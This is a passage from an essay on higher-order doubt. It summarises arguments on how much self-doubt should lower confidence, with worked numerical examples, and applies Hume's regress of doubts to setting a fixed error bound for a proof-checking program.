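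Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) argue in *Skepticism about Reasoning* that logic alone cannot settle whether a doubt should lower confidence. If someone is 90 per cent confident of a claim, then decides there is a 20 per cent chance that they reasoned badly and that 60 per cent would be the right level of confidence if they had, their confidence should fall to 84 per cent. But a person who tends to be underconfident should become more confident after the same kind of reflection. The paper also describes doubt as a widening range. If the range starts at 0.80 to 0.85, and the first doubt adds 0.05 at each end and each later doubt adds half as much as the one before, the range never extends beyond 0.70 to 0.95. If the additions don't shrink, it eventually covers everything from 0 to 1.

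They conclude that people need evidence, such as their own record in similar reasoning, to know the direction and size of a correction. For a checker, hardware failure counts from data centres and tests with invalid proofs could provide this evidence.

Hume thought that people escape the regress by nature, because after the second or third doubt the reasoning becomes strained and stops convincing them. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, objects that reason never obliged anyone to continue. A program will continue until its code stops it, so its designers have to decide where the doubts stop. In the example above, they could set $\varepsilon$ to $2\times10^{-6}$, which covers every level of the series, and have the agent use that figure without recalculating it.
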